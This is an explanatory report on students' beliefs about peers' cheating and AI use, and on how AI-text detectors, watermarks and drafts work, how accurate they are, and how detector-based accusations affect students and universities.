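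*LLM Use, Cheating, and Academic Integrity in Software Engineering Education* (2026) surveyed students. Of the participants, 35 (about 30%) chose peer norms as a reason for misusing chatbots, and participants wrote of pressure to conform or stay competitive. Slightly more, 39, chose the belief that nobody would detect the misuse. *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) used experiments with real stakes and found that fear of falling behind drove parents' demand for unrestricted AI tools for teenagers' education. The parents weren't breaking any rule, so the experiments show that this fear affects choices about AI but don't show that it makes people cheat.

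Students' beliefs about each other can lead to cheating in different ways, and a university would need a different remedy for each. News that a classmate got caught can counter the belief that cheating works, but it doesn't help a student who has dropped in the class rankings. Telling students how many of their classmates cheat removes the excuse that everyone does it, but only if the number is low.

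### The correlation between own and peers' cheating

Zhao and colleagues use the term perceived peer cheating effect for the correlation between how much students cheat and how much they think their peers cheat. They found 63 studies that measured both, with 79 estimates of the correlation from 77,871 students. They removed 36 estimates as outliers because their 95% confidence intervals did not overlap with that of the average. The remaining 43 estimates came from 24,181 students, in papers published between 1941 and 2021. The average correlation was 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.39.

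A correlation of 1 would mean that students' own cheating rose exactly in step with the cheating they perceived, and 0 would mean no such relationship. If half the students at a college cheated and half thought cheating was common, a correlation of 0.37 would mean that 68.5% of those who thought it common cheated, compared with 31.5% of the rest.

The rule discards the estimates that disagree most with the average, so the remaining ones are bound to agree with each other, and the interval from 0.35 to 0.39 looks more precise than it should. The rule is also more likely to remove large studies, because their confidence intervals are narrow and less likely to overlap with the average. It removed 36 of the 79 estimates (46%), but these included 69% of the students. The average correlation hardly changes when all 79 estimates are included, at 0.40, but the interval widens to 0.35 to 0.44, which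 probably reflects the uncertainty better.

Few other factors correlate as strongly with cheating. Zhao and colleagues compared their result with 50 estimates from earlier reviews, and only three were larger: neutralization (0.43), psychopathy (0.40) and impulsivity (0.39). Those differences could be due to chance. The correlation was the same in North America as elsewhere and did not change with the year of publication. It was 0.41 for homework and other assignments, where students now use AI most. However, only two estimates covered cheating on assignments alone, and they were far too imprecise to show whether the correlation differs from that for tests.

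The correlation was stronger in countries with more collectivist cultures and weaker in more religious ones. Zhao and colleagues had only national scores for these traits, and the scores are closely related, so their analysis can't show which trait matters, or whether it matters for individual students.

None of this shows that beliefs about peers cause cheating. A student who already cheats may decide that everyone else does too, either to feel better or because she assumes others are like her. Students who are willing to cheat may become friends and then correctly report that their friends cheat. Two students in a course with a careless instructor may both cheat and both see others do it, without either influencing the other. And a student who is frank about her own cheating in a survey is probably also frank about her classmates'.

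Henslee, Settles and colleagues surveyed 703 first-year engineering students for *Students' Perceptions of Self and Peers Predict Self-Reports of Cheating* and found that those who thought cheating was common were more likely to report having cheated. Every explanation in the previous paragraph fits that result, so more surveys of this kind wouldn't show which one is right.

### Influence and selection at the military academies

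*Peer Effects in Academic Cheating* (Carrell, Malmstrom and West, 2008) is the best-known attempt to separate these explanations. It used anonymous surveys that Malmstrom had mailed between 1986 and 2005 to more than 4,900 graduates of the three main US military academies (Army, Navy and Air Force). The 2,060 who replied (42%) came from the classes of 1959 to 2002. Each graduate named an academy and a four-year group of classes, and the researchers treated everyone in the same group at the same academy as peers. About 17% admitted cheating at the academy and 53% in high school.

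Carrell and colleagues had to rule out the possibility that cadets prone to cheating had chosen the same academy. The admissions rules helped somewhat because they limit applicants' choice. An applicant needs a nomination, usually from a member of Congress, and each member can have only five appointees at an academy at a time. Someone who applies to all three academies may therefore end up at the one with a vacancy for their district. Also, no academy consistently admitted the most students who had cheated in high school.

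They also tested for selection. If chance determined which cadets became classmates, a cadet's cheating in high school should be unrelated to that of future classmates. In the raw data the two were related, mostly in the four earliest groups of classes. The relationship was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between academies and for trends at each academy over time. They kept those adjustments in their main estimates and got similar results from the later classes alone.

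If two roommates both cheat, a survey can't show who influenced whom. Carrell and colleagues got around this by using cheating in high school, which the cadets' academy classmates couldn't have caused because it happened before they met. They predicted each group's cheating rate from its members' high school cheating, then tested whether a cadet was more likely to cheat in a group with a higher predicted rate.

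They estimated that one additional cheater at an academy led to 0.61 to 0.75 further cheaters. In a group of 1,000, one more cheater raises the share of cheaters by 0.1 percentage points, which raises each cadet's chance of cheating by 0.061 to 0.075 points. Across the group, that adds up to 0.61 to 0.75 people. They separately estimated that admitting one more student who had cheated in high school led to 0.33 to 0.47 more cheaters at the academy, including the chance that the new student would cheat again.

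Weaker students seemed easier to influence. The estimated effect of classmates who had cheated often in high school was 0.58 for the bottom quarter of the class and 0.08 for the top quarter.

Cadets who knew of a violation were more likely to report it at the academies with less cheating. Carrell and colleagues took this as a sign that cheating spreads through growing tolerance, rather than by overloading investigators. With only three academies to compare, that is a reasonable guess at best.

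Carrell and colleagues' study is much stronger evidence of influence than a plain correlation, but it depends on graduates' memories of both high school and college. If graduates from some years were franker than others, they would have admitted more cheating in both places, which would look like peer influence. To check honesty, the researchers compared graduates' answers with honor cases at one academy. The number of cases rose and fell with the amount of cheating graduates later admitted, at about one case for every three cheaters. When the researchers repeated early surveys in 2004, answers about cheating had changed significantly in only two of 30 groups. Each group's cheating rate is still based on about 60 people.

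The method also assumes that classmates' high school cheating matters only because it leads them to cheat at the academy. A cadet who cheated in high school and then stopped might still tell friends that cheating is no big deal, and the researchers couldn't separate that influence from the effect of cheating at the academy.

### The social multiplier

A new cheater can influence others, who can influence others in turn. The social multiplier is the total number of cheaters that one additional cheater eventually leads to, counting that first one. If each cheater leads to b further cheaters, one new cheater leads to b others in the first round, b × b in the second and so on:

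1 + b + b² + b³ + … = 1/(1 − b)

The sum has a limit only if b is less than 1. It is about 2.6 when b = 0.61 and 4 when b = 0.75. Carrell and colleagues round their results to three. At one point they write that one additional cheater creates roughly three new ones, but the three in their formula include the original cheater, so the number of others is about two.

The same arithmetic applies when a university stops students from cheating. If b = 2/3, the multiplier is 3. Suppose closer supervision stops 10 students from cheating. Without their example, 6.7 others don't cheat either, then 4.4 more, then 3.0, and the total approaches 30. A university that counted only the first 10 would underestimate the benefit of supervision by two-thirds.

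Carrell and colleagues call their multiplier a long-run upper bound because it assumes endless rounds. In the example, the total is about 24 after three rounds, and by then many of the students may have graduated. The multiplier is also very sensitive to b. The lower estimate of 0.61 has a standard error of 0.11, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.83, which implies a multiplier between about 1.6 and 5.9.

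Carrell and colleagues were unsure whether the effect would be larger or smaller at ordinary colleges. Military academies teach teamwork, which may make cadets more open to influence, but they also select for leadership, which may make them less so. Cadets also live together for four years under a strict honor code. At a large commuter university, students know much less about how their classmates do their work.

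### What experiments add

Experiments can show whether students' beliefs about their peers lead them to cheat, rather than the reverse, because the experimenter controls what students learn about their peers. *The Effects of Peer Influence, Honor Codes, and Personality Traits* (Malesky, Grist and colleagues, 2021) used deception in a laboratory experiment with 361 undergraduates to test how peer influence, an honor code and personality affected cheating. Peer influence had the largest effect. Students who scored high on openness, a trait associated with curiosity and a taste for new experiences, were also more likely to cheat.

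This supports the view that some of the correlation is due to influence, and it fits the weak results for honor codes in other experiments. We can infer less from it about how large the influence is in a real course. Laboratory students encounter peer influence staged by the experimenter just before they can cheat, whereas a student writing an essay at home has weeks of mixed impressions of what her classmates do.

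Peer effects are hard to measure in a field experiment. In Dench and Joyce's test of an announcement about plagiarism detection, a student who heard the announcement could pass it on to friends who hadn't. If those friends also stopped copying, both groups would improve, and the announcement would seem to have done nothing. To avoid this, an experimenter has to assign whole courses or groups of friends to hear the announcement, which takes far more students.

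### What students believe about each other's AI use

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, surveyed students at Middlebury College in Vermont from December 2024 to February 2025 about their own AI use and their peers'. Of the college's 2,760 students, 739 responded, and 474 gave usable answers about their peers. On average, these 474 guessed that 64.5% of Middlebury students regularly used generative AI for schoolwork. Of the same group, 62.0% said they used it at least occasionally, meaning a few times a month. The average guess was nearly right, although individual guesses varied widely.

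An earlier version of the paper drew the opposite conclusion from much the same answers. Students guessed, on average, that 65.2% of their peers used AI regularly. The paper compared this with the 82.5% who used it at all, even a few times a semester, and concluded that students systematically underestimated their peers' use. But about 37% of students used AI several times a week, so if that is what "regularly" means, students overestimated by nearly 28 points. "Regularly" could reasonably mean any of these frequencies.

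*A Scaffolded GenAI Lab in Early Undergraduate CS* (2025) has the same problem. It concludes that computing and engineering students underestimate how many of their peers use AI for homework. About 75% of the students had used it at least occasionally, and only half guessed that the share was 75% or more. But only 32% used it moderately or very often, and 85% thought that at least half of their peers used it.

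Contractor and Reyes also asked about classes with different AI policies. The table compares students' average guess of how many peers use AI under each policy with the share who said they would be likely or extremely likely to use it themselves. The guesses come from the earlier version of the paper, and the students' own intentions come from the December 2026 version.

| Class policy | Average guess for peers (%) | Likely to use AI themselves (%) |
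|---|---|---|
| AI allowed | 72.2 | 52.5 |
| No explicit policy | 62.7 | 42.2 |
| AI banned | 43.5 | 13.3 |

The gap is about 20 points where AI is allowed or the class has no policy, and 30 points where it is banned. Students have no reason to hide use that an instructor allows, so the 20 points probably come from how the questions were asked. The right-hand column leaves out undecided students, some of whom would use AI. The extra 10 points under a ban suggest that students either overestimate how many of their classmates would break the rule or are less willing to admit that they would break it themselves.

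Students also thought a ban would affect others less than it affected them. They estimated that a ban would cut their peers' AI use by about 40%, from 72.2% to 43.5%, while their own intentions to use it fell by three-quarters. In written answers, some called blanket bans unfair because they put students who obey at a disadvantage to those who use AI secretly. This fear of falling behind depends on how many students they think are using AI secretly.

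Other surveys have found much larger gaps. The University of Michigan's *Results of the Fall 2025 U-M Undergraduate Student GenAI Sentiment Survey* reports 1,611 responses from students whose instructors had volunteered to share the questionnaire. Only 20% said they usually or always used AI, but 74% thought their peers did. While 78% said they usually or always followed AI policies, 80% thought their peers followed them sometimes at most. The Hechinger Report's *Sex, drugs and … AI* describes a smaller survey of 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago, in which 60% said they used AI and 90% believed the average student did.

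Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026), in *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, surveyed Dartmouth students, graduating high school seniors and a broader sample of American college students. Students reported much more misuse of AI by their peers than by themselves. Contractor and Reyes cite the Dartmouth figures for drafting essays, 17.0% for students' own use and 63.4% for their peers' use, and note that 39.9% of Dartmouth students felt pushed by their peers to use AI.

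Some gaps between what students report about themselves and about their peers are less alarming than they look. *Students Say They Don’t Use AI in Harmful Ways, but Peers Do* (Whitford, 2026) reports that a minority of American college students said they used AI for tasks such as writing essays or solving problem sets, while most said they knew peers who did. Both can easily be true. If 17% of students draft essays with AI, a student with ten friends has about an 84% chance (1 − 0.83¹⁰) of knowing at least one who does.

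The Michigan figures are harder to reconcile, because most students can't follow the rules more closely than most students do. The university says students may under-report behavior that others would disapprove of, or may overestimate how common it is among their peers, as they do with drinking. Chirikov and colleagues' indirect estimate for 2024, at least 9% of AI users, is far below what most students seem to believe, which suggests that overestimation explains much of the gap. But the technology has spread since then, and 46% of Princeton's engineering seniors admitted in 2026 to using AI when it was banned.

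High school students' beliefs about each other may be more accurate. In *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried* (2025), a survey about AI in computing education at several institutions, 80% of high school students believed that many or almost all of their classmates used AI in ways their instructors wouldn't approve of. Only 25% said they had never done so themselves, compared with 66% of college students and 51% of university students. Telling high school students the true figure would confirm what they already think.

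### What students can see of each other's AI use

A student can tell that a classmate with a crib sheet in an exam is cheating, but it is harder to tell when the classmate has a chatbot open on a laptop in the library. The student doesn't know which course the work is for, what its rules are, or whether the chatbot is explaining a theorem or writing the proof.

This ambiguity can make cheating look more common than it is. In the 2024 survey by Chirikov and colleagues, about 66 of every 100 students used AI and about 6 had cheated with it. A student who assumed that a third of AI users were cheating would estimate 22 cheaters per 100 students, almost four times the survey's figure. As universities allow AI in more courses, students will see classmates using chatbots more often, and their estimates of cheating may rise even if cheating doesn't.

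Permitted AI use also protects students who cheat. They look the same as the dozens of students who are allowed to use it, so their friends have no occasion to disapprove.

Students also hide their AI use, so what they see of it is an even worse guide to what is normal. *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) reports interviews with 19 computing students, who overwhelmingly concealed their use from classmates and instructors. Some closed tabs or dimmed the screen when others were around. Eight were comfortable sharing their use in some settings, such as with close friends or where others were already using AI openly. Students may therefore base their idea of normal use mostly on people who use AI as they do. If students who use AI within the rules also hide it, their classmates don't see examples of acceptable use.

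*Psychological Determinants of Academic Integrity in the Use of Generative AI* (Dagtekin and Erkalkan, 2026) reviewed 16 studies and policy documents published between 2022 and March 2026. The factors that came up most often in cheating with AI were moral disengagement (reasoning that makes misconduct seem harmless or normal), social influence and the clarity of the rules. One of the studies, by Huang and colleagues, found that peer influence was strongly associated with cheating and that classroom rules mattered more than the university's general policy. Dagtekin and Erkalkan argue that a university can make misconduct seem normal by saying nothing about it, because students then go by what they think their peers are doing.

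Dagtekin and Erkalkan's argument is plausible, and instructors could easily act on it by telling a class which uses of AI are fine for an assignment and why. But they collected no data of their own, chose the 16 texts they reviewed for relevance, and didn't estimate the size of any effect. Most of what they say about peers comes from surveys that can't show whether students are influenced by their peers or choose peers who already behave like them.

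Hidden use also weakens the case for applying the academies' multiplier to AI. A cadet's cheating could influence others only if they knew about it. If nobody knows that a student has a chatbot write her essays, stopping her will not change what her classmates do. If b were 0.3 instead of 2/3, the multiplier would be 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.4, and preventing 10 cases directly would prevent about 14 in total instead of 30. Students could still cheat because they believe others do, but those beliefs would come from headlines, jokes and seeing permitted use. A university doesn't change them by catching a few cheaters.

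### Publishing the true rate

If students overestimate how much their peers cheat, a university could tell them the real figure. Colleges have tried this with drinking. In the deterrence model, a low figure would make cheating feel more wrong, because students could no longer believe that everyone does it. It would also reassure honest students that few classmates are getting ahead of them by cheating.

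Whether announcing the true rate of cheating helps depends on that rate and on how widely students' guesses vary. Suppose five students guess that 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 70% of their classmates use AI when it is banned, an average of 40%. If the university announces that the rate is 13%, four of them learn that cheating is rarer than they thought, and one learns that it is slightly more common. If it announces 46%, three learn that cheating is more common than they thought. The two students with the lowest guesses were the furthest off, and they may also be the least likely to have cheated so far.

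An announcement about AI use in general would be riskier than one about cheating. Middlebury students' average guess was close to the share who used AI at least occasionally, so publishing that figure would barely change the average guess but could make the many students who guessed low feel behind their peers. In the earlier version of their paper, Contractor and Reyes suggested that underestimating peers' use might protect students if AI harms their learning. They also warned that stories of universal cheating could encourage students who would otherwise use AI responsibly to break the rules.

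Telling students how many of their peers follow AI policies works only if they believe the figure. At Michigan, only 2% thought that other students always followed the policies. If told that 78% of their peers report usually or always following them, many would conclude that their peers lie in surveys. A list experiment, which hides individual answers, would address that objection, but its margin of error may be too wide to produce a convincing figure.

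Case numbers are a poor guide to how many students cheat. A student who mistook the UK rate of 7.5 proven or recorded AI cases per 1,000 students for the rate of cheating would find it reassuringly low. A student who knew that many of her friends had submitted a chatbot's text would conclude from the same figure that hardly any of them got caught.

Where cheating really is common, a university would do better to publish what students disapprove of than how many of them cheat. In the high school study by Chen, Lee and colleagues, 83% of students said that schools should never allow chatbots to complete entire assignments. A figure like that corrects the injunctive norm without revealing how many classmates break the rule, and it can be true even at a school where most students have cheated in some way. The wording still matters, because in the German exams merely asking for a signature seems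 to have suggested to students that cheating was common. A poster about AI misuse in every corridor could do the same.

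## Detecting AI-written work

Warnings, penalties and news that a classmate was caught all depend on instructors being able to tell which students used a chatbot. Instructors can often tell when work has been copied. Goldbach (2026), who spent a decade building plagiarism-detection tools, explains in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* that the evidence held up in a hearing because a copied paragraph had a source and a date. A similarity checker finds the matching passage, and the instructor can compare the two texts. The student can then respond, perhaps by showing that she cited the source or that the phrase is common.

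A chatbot composes new sentences, so there is usually no source to find. Instead, an instructor can use an AI-text detector, software that estimates whether generative AI wrote a text and gives a score or a label. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that nobody can cross-check this result, because the detector provides no evidence for it. A student whose essay scores 90% can only say that the score is wrong.

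Some AI text contains errors that an instructor can check, such as references to articles that don't exist, but these are not conclusive evidence of AI use. In *AI and academic misconduct*, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the ombudsman for students in England and Wales, describes a case in which a university treated a postgraduate's false references as a strong sign of AI use. The student blamed poor record-keeping and supplied the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay. After the OIA raised concerns, the university agreed to reconsider.

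### How detectors work

Detectors use three main methods, which Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) compare in *Style as a Confound*. The oldest measures how predictable a text is. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, gives every possible next word a probability and tends to choose likely ones. A detector can run such a model over an essay, note the probability of each word that the student used, and combine the probabilities into a number called perplexity:

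perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If four words in a row have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity is 2.8, which is about the same as choosing among three equally likely words each time. If the probabilities are 0.1, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.01, the perplexity is 32. Low perplexity suggests AI writing. Some detectors also measure burstiness, which is how much the predictability varies within a text, because human writing tends to vary more. But a student who uses common words and standard phrases also writes predictable text, which a detector can mistake for AI writing.

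Newer detectors compare probabilities from more than one model or look for subtler patterns in them. Binoculars, for example, compares how improbable a text is under one model with how improbable a closely related model's predictions are under the first model. An unusual topic raises both numbers, so comparing them partly cancels out the topic's effect.

The third method is to train a classifier on large collections of human and AI writing. According to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), the company behind Pangram, a commercial detector, pairs human texts with closely matching AI texts, which stops the classifier from relying on subject matter. The company also retrains the classifier on human texts it wrongly flagged. Outsiders can't always tell which method a detector uses. The same paper describes GPTZero, another commercial detector,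 as a trained classifier, while the research group Epoch AI describes it as relying on perplexity and burstiness.

Whatever the method, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the detector calls a text AI-written. Suppose that at a threshold of 0.5, a detector catches 80% of AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. At 0.9, it might catch 60% and wrongly flag only 0.1%. A university that fears false accusations should choose the higher threshold. Jabarian and Imas (2025) argue in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* that institutions should decide how many false accusations they will tolerate to catch more AI text, and compare detectors on that basis.

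Raising a detector's threshold for flagging text doesn't always make it miss much more AI writing. When Karr and colleagues raised Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6, the share of AI rewrites it missed rose only from 10.5% to 13.8%. Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker many universities use, does not report AI scores below 20%, because it would rather miss some AI text than accuse honest students.

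### Watermarks and writing records

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a chatbot's developer builds into its text. For example, a secret key could split the possible next words into two halves at every step, and the chatbot would slightly favor one half. In 200 words written by a human, about 100 would come from the favored half by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. If a checker with the key counts 140, the chance that human writing would score that high is less than one in ten million.

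A watermark, a pattern that a developer builds into a chatbot's text, is much better evidence than a detector's score because the checker can calculate the chance of a false alarm without knowing anything about the student's style. But the developer has to add the watermark and let universities check for it. Students can also choose a chatbot without a watermark, and rewriting the text weakens the pattern. The review *AI Detection Tools* (Caner, 2025) recommends combining watermarks with fairer detectors and with assessments that look at how students work.

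Notes, drafts and a file's version history show how an essay developed. If 2,000 words appeared in a document within one second, the instructor can show the student that record and ask about it. The student may have an innocent explanation, such as having written the essay in another program. When a university uses file metadata, the OIA's *Casework note* advises it to explain what it thinks the metadata shows and let the student respond.

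These records also have limits, since a student can retype a chatbot's essay and an honest student may have kept no drafts. The University of Kentucky's teaching center, CELT, adds that asking students for evidence of how they worked can burden them with documentation that distracts from the work. Still, a version history is evidence about the student's own essay, unlike a detector's score, which shows only that the essay resembles other texts.

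### Accuracy in recent tests

Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors in the versions available in June 2026. The test included 495 human-written passages of about 500 words, which 99 authors had published before 2022. Three AI models wrote 297 passages from short prompts and another 297 that each imitated the style of one of those authors. The table shows the percentage of passages that each detector got wrong.

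| Text | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, blogs | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Human, fiction | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Human, science | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AI, short prompt | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AI in an author's style, blogs | 4 | 6 | 19 |
| AI in an author's style, fiction | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| AI in an author's style, science | 25 | 24 | 29 |

The first three rows show the false positive rate, the share of honest work that a detector wrongly flags. Finding no errors in 495 passages is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, or somewhat higher, since each author supplied five passages and these may resemble each other.

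Other tests also found very few false positives. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts, including Wikipedia pages and Reddit posts, and neither made a mistake. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both detectors on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed, which are closer to student work, and found very low false positive rates. The rates rose sharply when the researchers counted "mixed" verdicts as AI.

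Free detectors can be far worse. Jabarian and Imas found that open-source tools misclassified up to 78% of human text, and Park and colleagues found rates from 0% to 100% among 13 publicly available detectors. An instructor who uses the first detector that comes up online may therefore get a worthless answer. Even the commercial detectors in Jabarian and Imas's study were less accurate on passages under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth.

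Detectors do less well on ordinary coursework. *Trusting AI to detect AI?* (2026) tested 13 of them on more than 280,000 pieces of real student work and found that they performed acceptably on theses but failed systematically on short assignments and code. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) describes a smaller test, in which Lucky Atamhenwan of Central Queensland University ran 81 essays through Turnitin. Turnitin flagged none of the human-written essays, but it often overstated the amount of AI text in essays that contained 15% to 40%, and it understated the amount in those with 70% or more. Moorhouse and Jia write in *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy* (2026) that some universities set a score above which they may discipline a student. The software's error could push a student who used a little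 AI above that score.

Detectors also miss a lot of AI text that isn't straight from the chatbot. Pangram missed from 27% of AI-rewritten abstracts in the social sciences to 45% in the health sciences, and the share depended strongly on which model did the rewriting. Editing by students or software generally makes AI text harder to detect. Companies update their detectors and AI developers release new models, so published accuracy figures may soon be out of date.

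A second detector doesn't settle whether a student used AI. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 news articles that Pangram had labeled as AI, and GPTZero labeled 108 of them as human. Accused students often submit a favorable result from another detector, but if one detector clears about a fifth of the texts that another flags, some students who cheated will also be able to get a favorable result.

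### Permitted editing

The accuracy tests mostly compare human writing with chatbot writing, but many students submit something in between, often with permission. Karr and colleagues had an AI model improve the prose of 642 published abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the results and GPTZero 38% to 49%. The model could change more than a grammar checker would, but universities allow some students to use AI this way. If permitted editing counts as honest work, the false positive rate is tens of percent instead of a fraction of 1%.

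Pangram also flagged 15% of unaltered abstracts from 2023 to 2025. The rate was 27% in theology and 2% in chemistry. Karr and colleagues suggest that the long, formal words common in some fields raise the scores. But Pangram flagged none of the abstracts from 2013 to 2015, including 74 in theology. Theologians' vocabulary is unlikely to have changed that much in a decade, so most of the flagged authors had probably used AI.

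### Second-language writers and unnoticed exam scripts

The best-known evidence against detectors is a 2023 test of seven detectors on 91 English-exam essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors called 61% of these essays AI-generated, but they made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that vocabulary seemed to be the reason. The detectors flagged fewer of the non-native speakers' essays after the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the word choices, and more of the eighth-graders' essays after ChatGPT simplified the words.

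Turnitin responded that its detector showed a significant difference between native and non-native writers only on texts under 300 words. Park and colleagues later tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. The perplexity-type detectors flagged almost all of the manuscripts, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25%, and Binoculars flagged almost none. After professional editors polished the English, one detector's rate fell from 17% to 8%, while Fast-DetectGPT's rose to 32%.

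So the bias is not inevitable, and the 61% false positive rate no longer describes the best detectors. But Epoch AI tested work by well-known writers, and several of the other low rates come from published texts. These results are weak evidence about short essays by second-language students, where the risk of a false positive is probably greatest.

In another well-known study, from 2024, researchers at the University of Reading submitted AI-written answers to unsupervised psychology exams under the names of 33 invented students, and human markers raised no concerns about 94% of the submissions. Better detection software has since helped only with text that students submit more or less as the chatbot wrote it. Markers without a detector have no obvious advantage over those at Reading, and chatbots now write much better answers.

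### How many flags are wrong

A false positive rate of 1% does not mean that a flagged student is 99% likely to have used AI. That also depends on how many students did. Suppose 1,000 students each submit an essay, 20% of the essays are AI-written, and a detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It correctly flags 160 essays and wrongly flags 8. If only 5% are AI-written, it correctly flags 40 and wrongly flags 9.5 on average, so nearly one flag in five is wrong. In general, the share of flags that are correct is

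(b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of essays that are AI-written, s is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the false positive rate. The table keeps s at 80% and f at 1%.

| Essays AI-written | Correct flags per 1,000 essays | Wrong flags per 1,000 essays | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 24 | 9.7 | 71% |
| 5% | 40 | 9.5 | 81% |
| 12% | 96 | 8.8 | 92% |
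| 20% | 160 | 8 | 95% |

In Stephenson and Armstrong's polls, the share of students putting AI text straight into assessed work rose from 3% to 12% in two years. If essays followed the same pattern, the same detector's flags would be correct much more often now than two years ago, because more students use AI. Times Higher Education's *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (2026) reports that 9.8% of British work and 19.4% of American work scored above 80% on Turnitin's detector. Those figures include false positives and work by students who were allowed to use AI.

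Permitted AI editing affects the share of flags that are correct far more than the detector's mistakes on human text do. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 essays are AI-written, students wrote 300 and polished them with AI as the rules allowed, and the other 500 involved no AI. If the detector flags half of the polished essays, it flags 160 AI-written essays, 150 polished ones and 5 of the rest, so only about half of the flagged students have done anything wrong.

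An honest student's risk of being falsely flagged also adds up over a degree. If a student submits 40 essays and each has a 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. At Pangram's false positive rate on abstracts, one in 5,000, the chance would be about 0.8%. HEPI's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* recommends that universities publish the false positive rate they assume and compare it with the number of essays they receive.

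The 33% figure assumes that errors are independent, but a detector that mistakes a student's style for AI once will probably do it again. If 5% of students had a 20% chance of a false flag on each essay and other students had none, the overall rate would still be 1%, but those 5% would get about eight false flags each. An integrity office that treats a second flag as confirmation of the first would then punish students for how they write.

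In one complaint the OIA upheld, an autistic student told the university that the same software had already flagged an earlier essay and that staff had accepted it as the student's own work. A panel still gave the second essay zero. The OIA found that the panel hadn't properly considered the student's planning and preparation, and the university then reconsidered and cleared the student.

Drafts could greatly change the probability that a flagged student cheated. If 5% of essays are AI-written, a flagged essay has an 81% chance of being AI-written. Suppose 90% of honest students can produce convincing drafts and only 20% of cheaters can. The chance then falls to about 48% if the flagged student has convincing drafts and rises to 97% if not. The 90% and 20% are invented, and the 20% would rise if cheaters learned to fake drafts.

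### What accusations do to students

Orion Newby was in his first semester at Adelphi University in New York when his professor gave his history essay a zero in 2024. Turnitin had scored the essay 100% AI-generated, and the professor wrote that it did not sound like Newby or any other college student. Newby, who has learning disabilities, had worked on the essay with a tutor from the university's support program. He submitted results from two other detectors that classified it as human-written. The university ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop, and a second offense could have led to expulsion. His family told Newsday they spent a six-figure sum on legal costs.

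In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), a New York judge ordered Adelphi to clear a student's record. According to LCW's *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record For Student* (2026), the court found that the university had not addressed his evidence or given him the adviser and hearing he was entitled to under its own rules. The officer who found him responsible had also decided his appeal. The ruling concerns how the university reached its decision, and the judge did not ban detectors.

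The OIA similarly holds that a university has to prove misconduct and the student doesn't have to disprove it. In one case, a panel recorded that an international student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase, but the OIA read the transcript of the oral examination and found that the student had only mentioned using Google to look up synonyms. The university had also ignored its own rule about asking for notes and drafts. In another case, the OIA found that a university had questioned a student long after they had written the work, without first showing them any of its evidence.

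Such cases are only a small part of the total. Students can normally complain to the OIA only after finishing their university's own procedure. The OIA said AI was not an area of rapid growth in its 2025 casework, and it thinks students may be less likely to complain when the penalty is light. Some students who don't complain may have accepted a penalty for something they didn't do, and nobody counts them.

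AI detection can also affect students who are never accused. In a comment on Aformeziem's *Catching the wrong students*, an employee of Studiosity, which sells study support, reported a YouGov survey in which 75% of students who used AI felt stressed about false accusations, rising to 81% of international students. Moorhouse and Jia describe anxious students paying strangers to check their detection scores before they submit. An honest student who gets a high score has good reason to rewrite sentences that were fine.

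### Universities that have dropped detectors

Several universities have decided that AI detectors are too risky. Aformeziem reports that UCLA and the University of California, San Diego stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in 2024, followed by the University of Waterloo in Canada in September 2025 and Curtin University in Australia in January 2026. Kentucky has no license for a detector and advises instructors against using one. IT-Online reports that major South African universities are also switching detectors off. Bowdoin's *The Case Against AI Detectors* reports that detectors often give the same text very different scores on repeat runs.

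UK universities have mostly kept their AI detectors, according to an article by Aformeziem, who wants them to stop using detector scores as the main evidence of misconduct. In a reply, Charles Knight gave an economic reason for keeping the detectors. Take-home essays are cheap to set and mark, and the alternatives take more staff time.

Dropping detection software doesn't end false accusations, because instructors will still suspect some students whose essays sound unlike them. Instructors' judgment can also be biased, and it has no published error rate. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* cites anecdotal evidence that people, like detectors, may mistake autistic writers' style for AI.

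### Whether an imperfect detector still helps

Turnitin's own staff don't claim that a score is proof. Josh Johnston, its vice-president of AI, told Times Higher Education that detection "should serve as a kick-off to a conversation". Nelson (2026), a Turnitin product director, argues in *In the AI arms race, teachers can use detection tools* that a detector gives teachers the confidence to have that conversation. Others value detectors as a deterrent. Jim Samuel, who studies AI at Rutgers University, told Newsday that it is usually hard to be sure a student used AI, but that it would be counterproductive to let students think they can get top grades that way.

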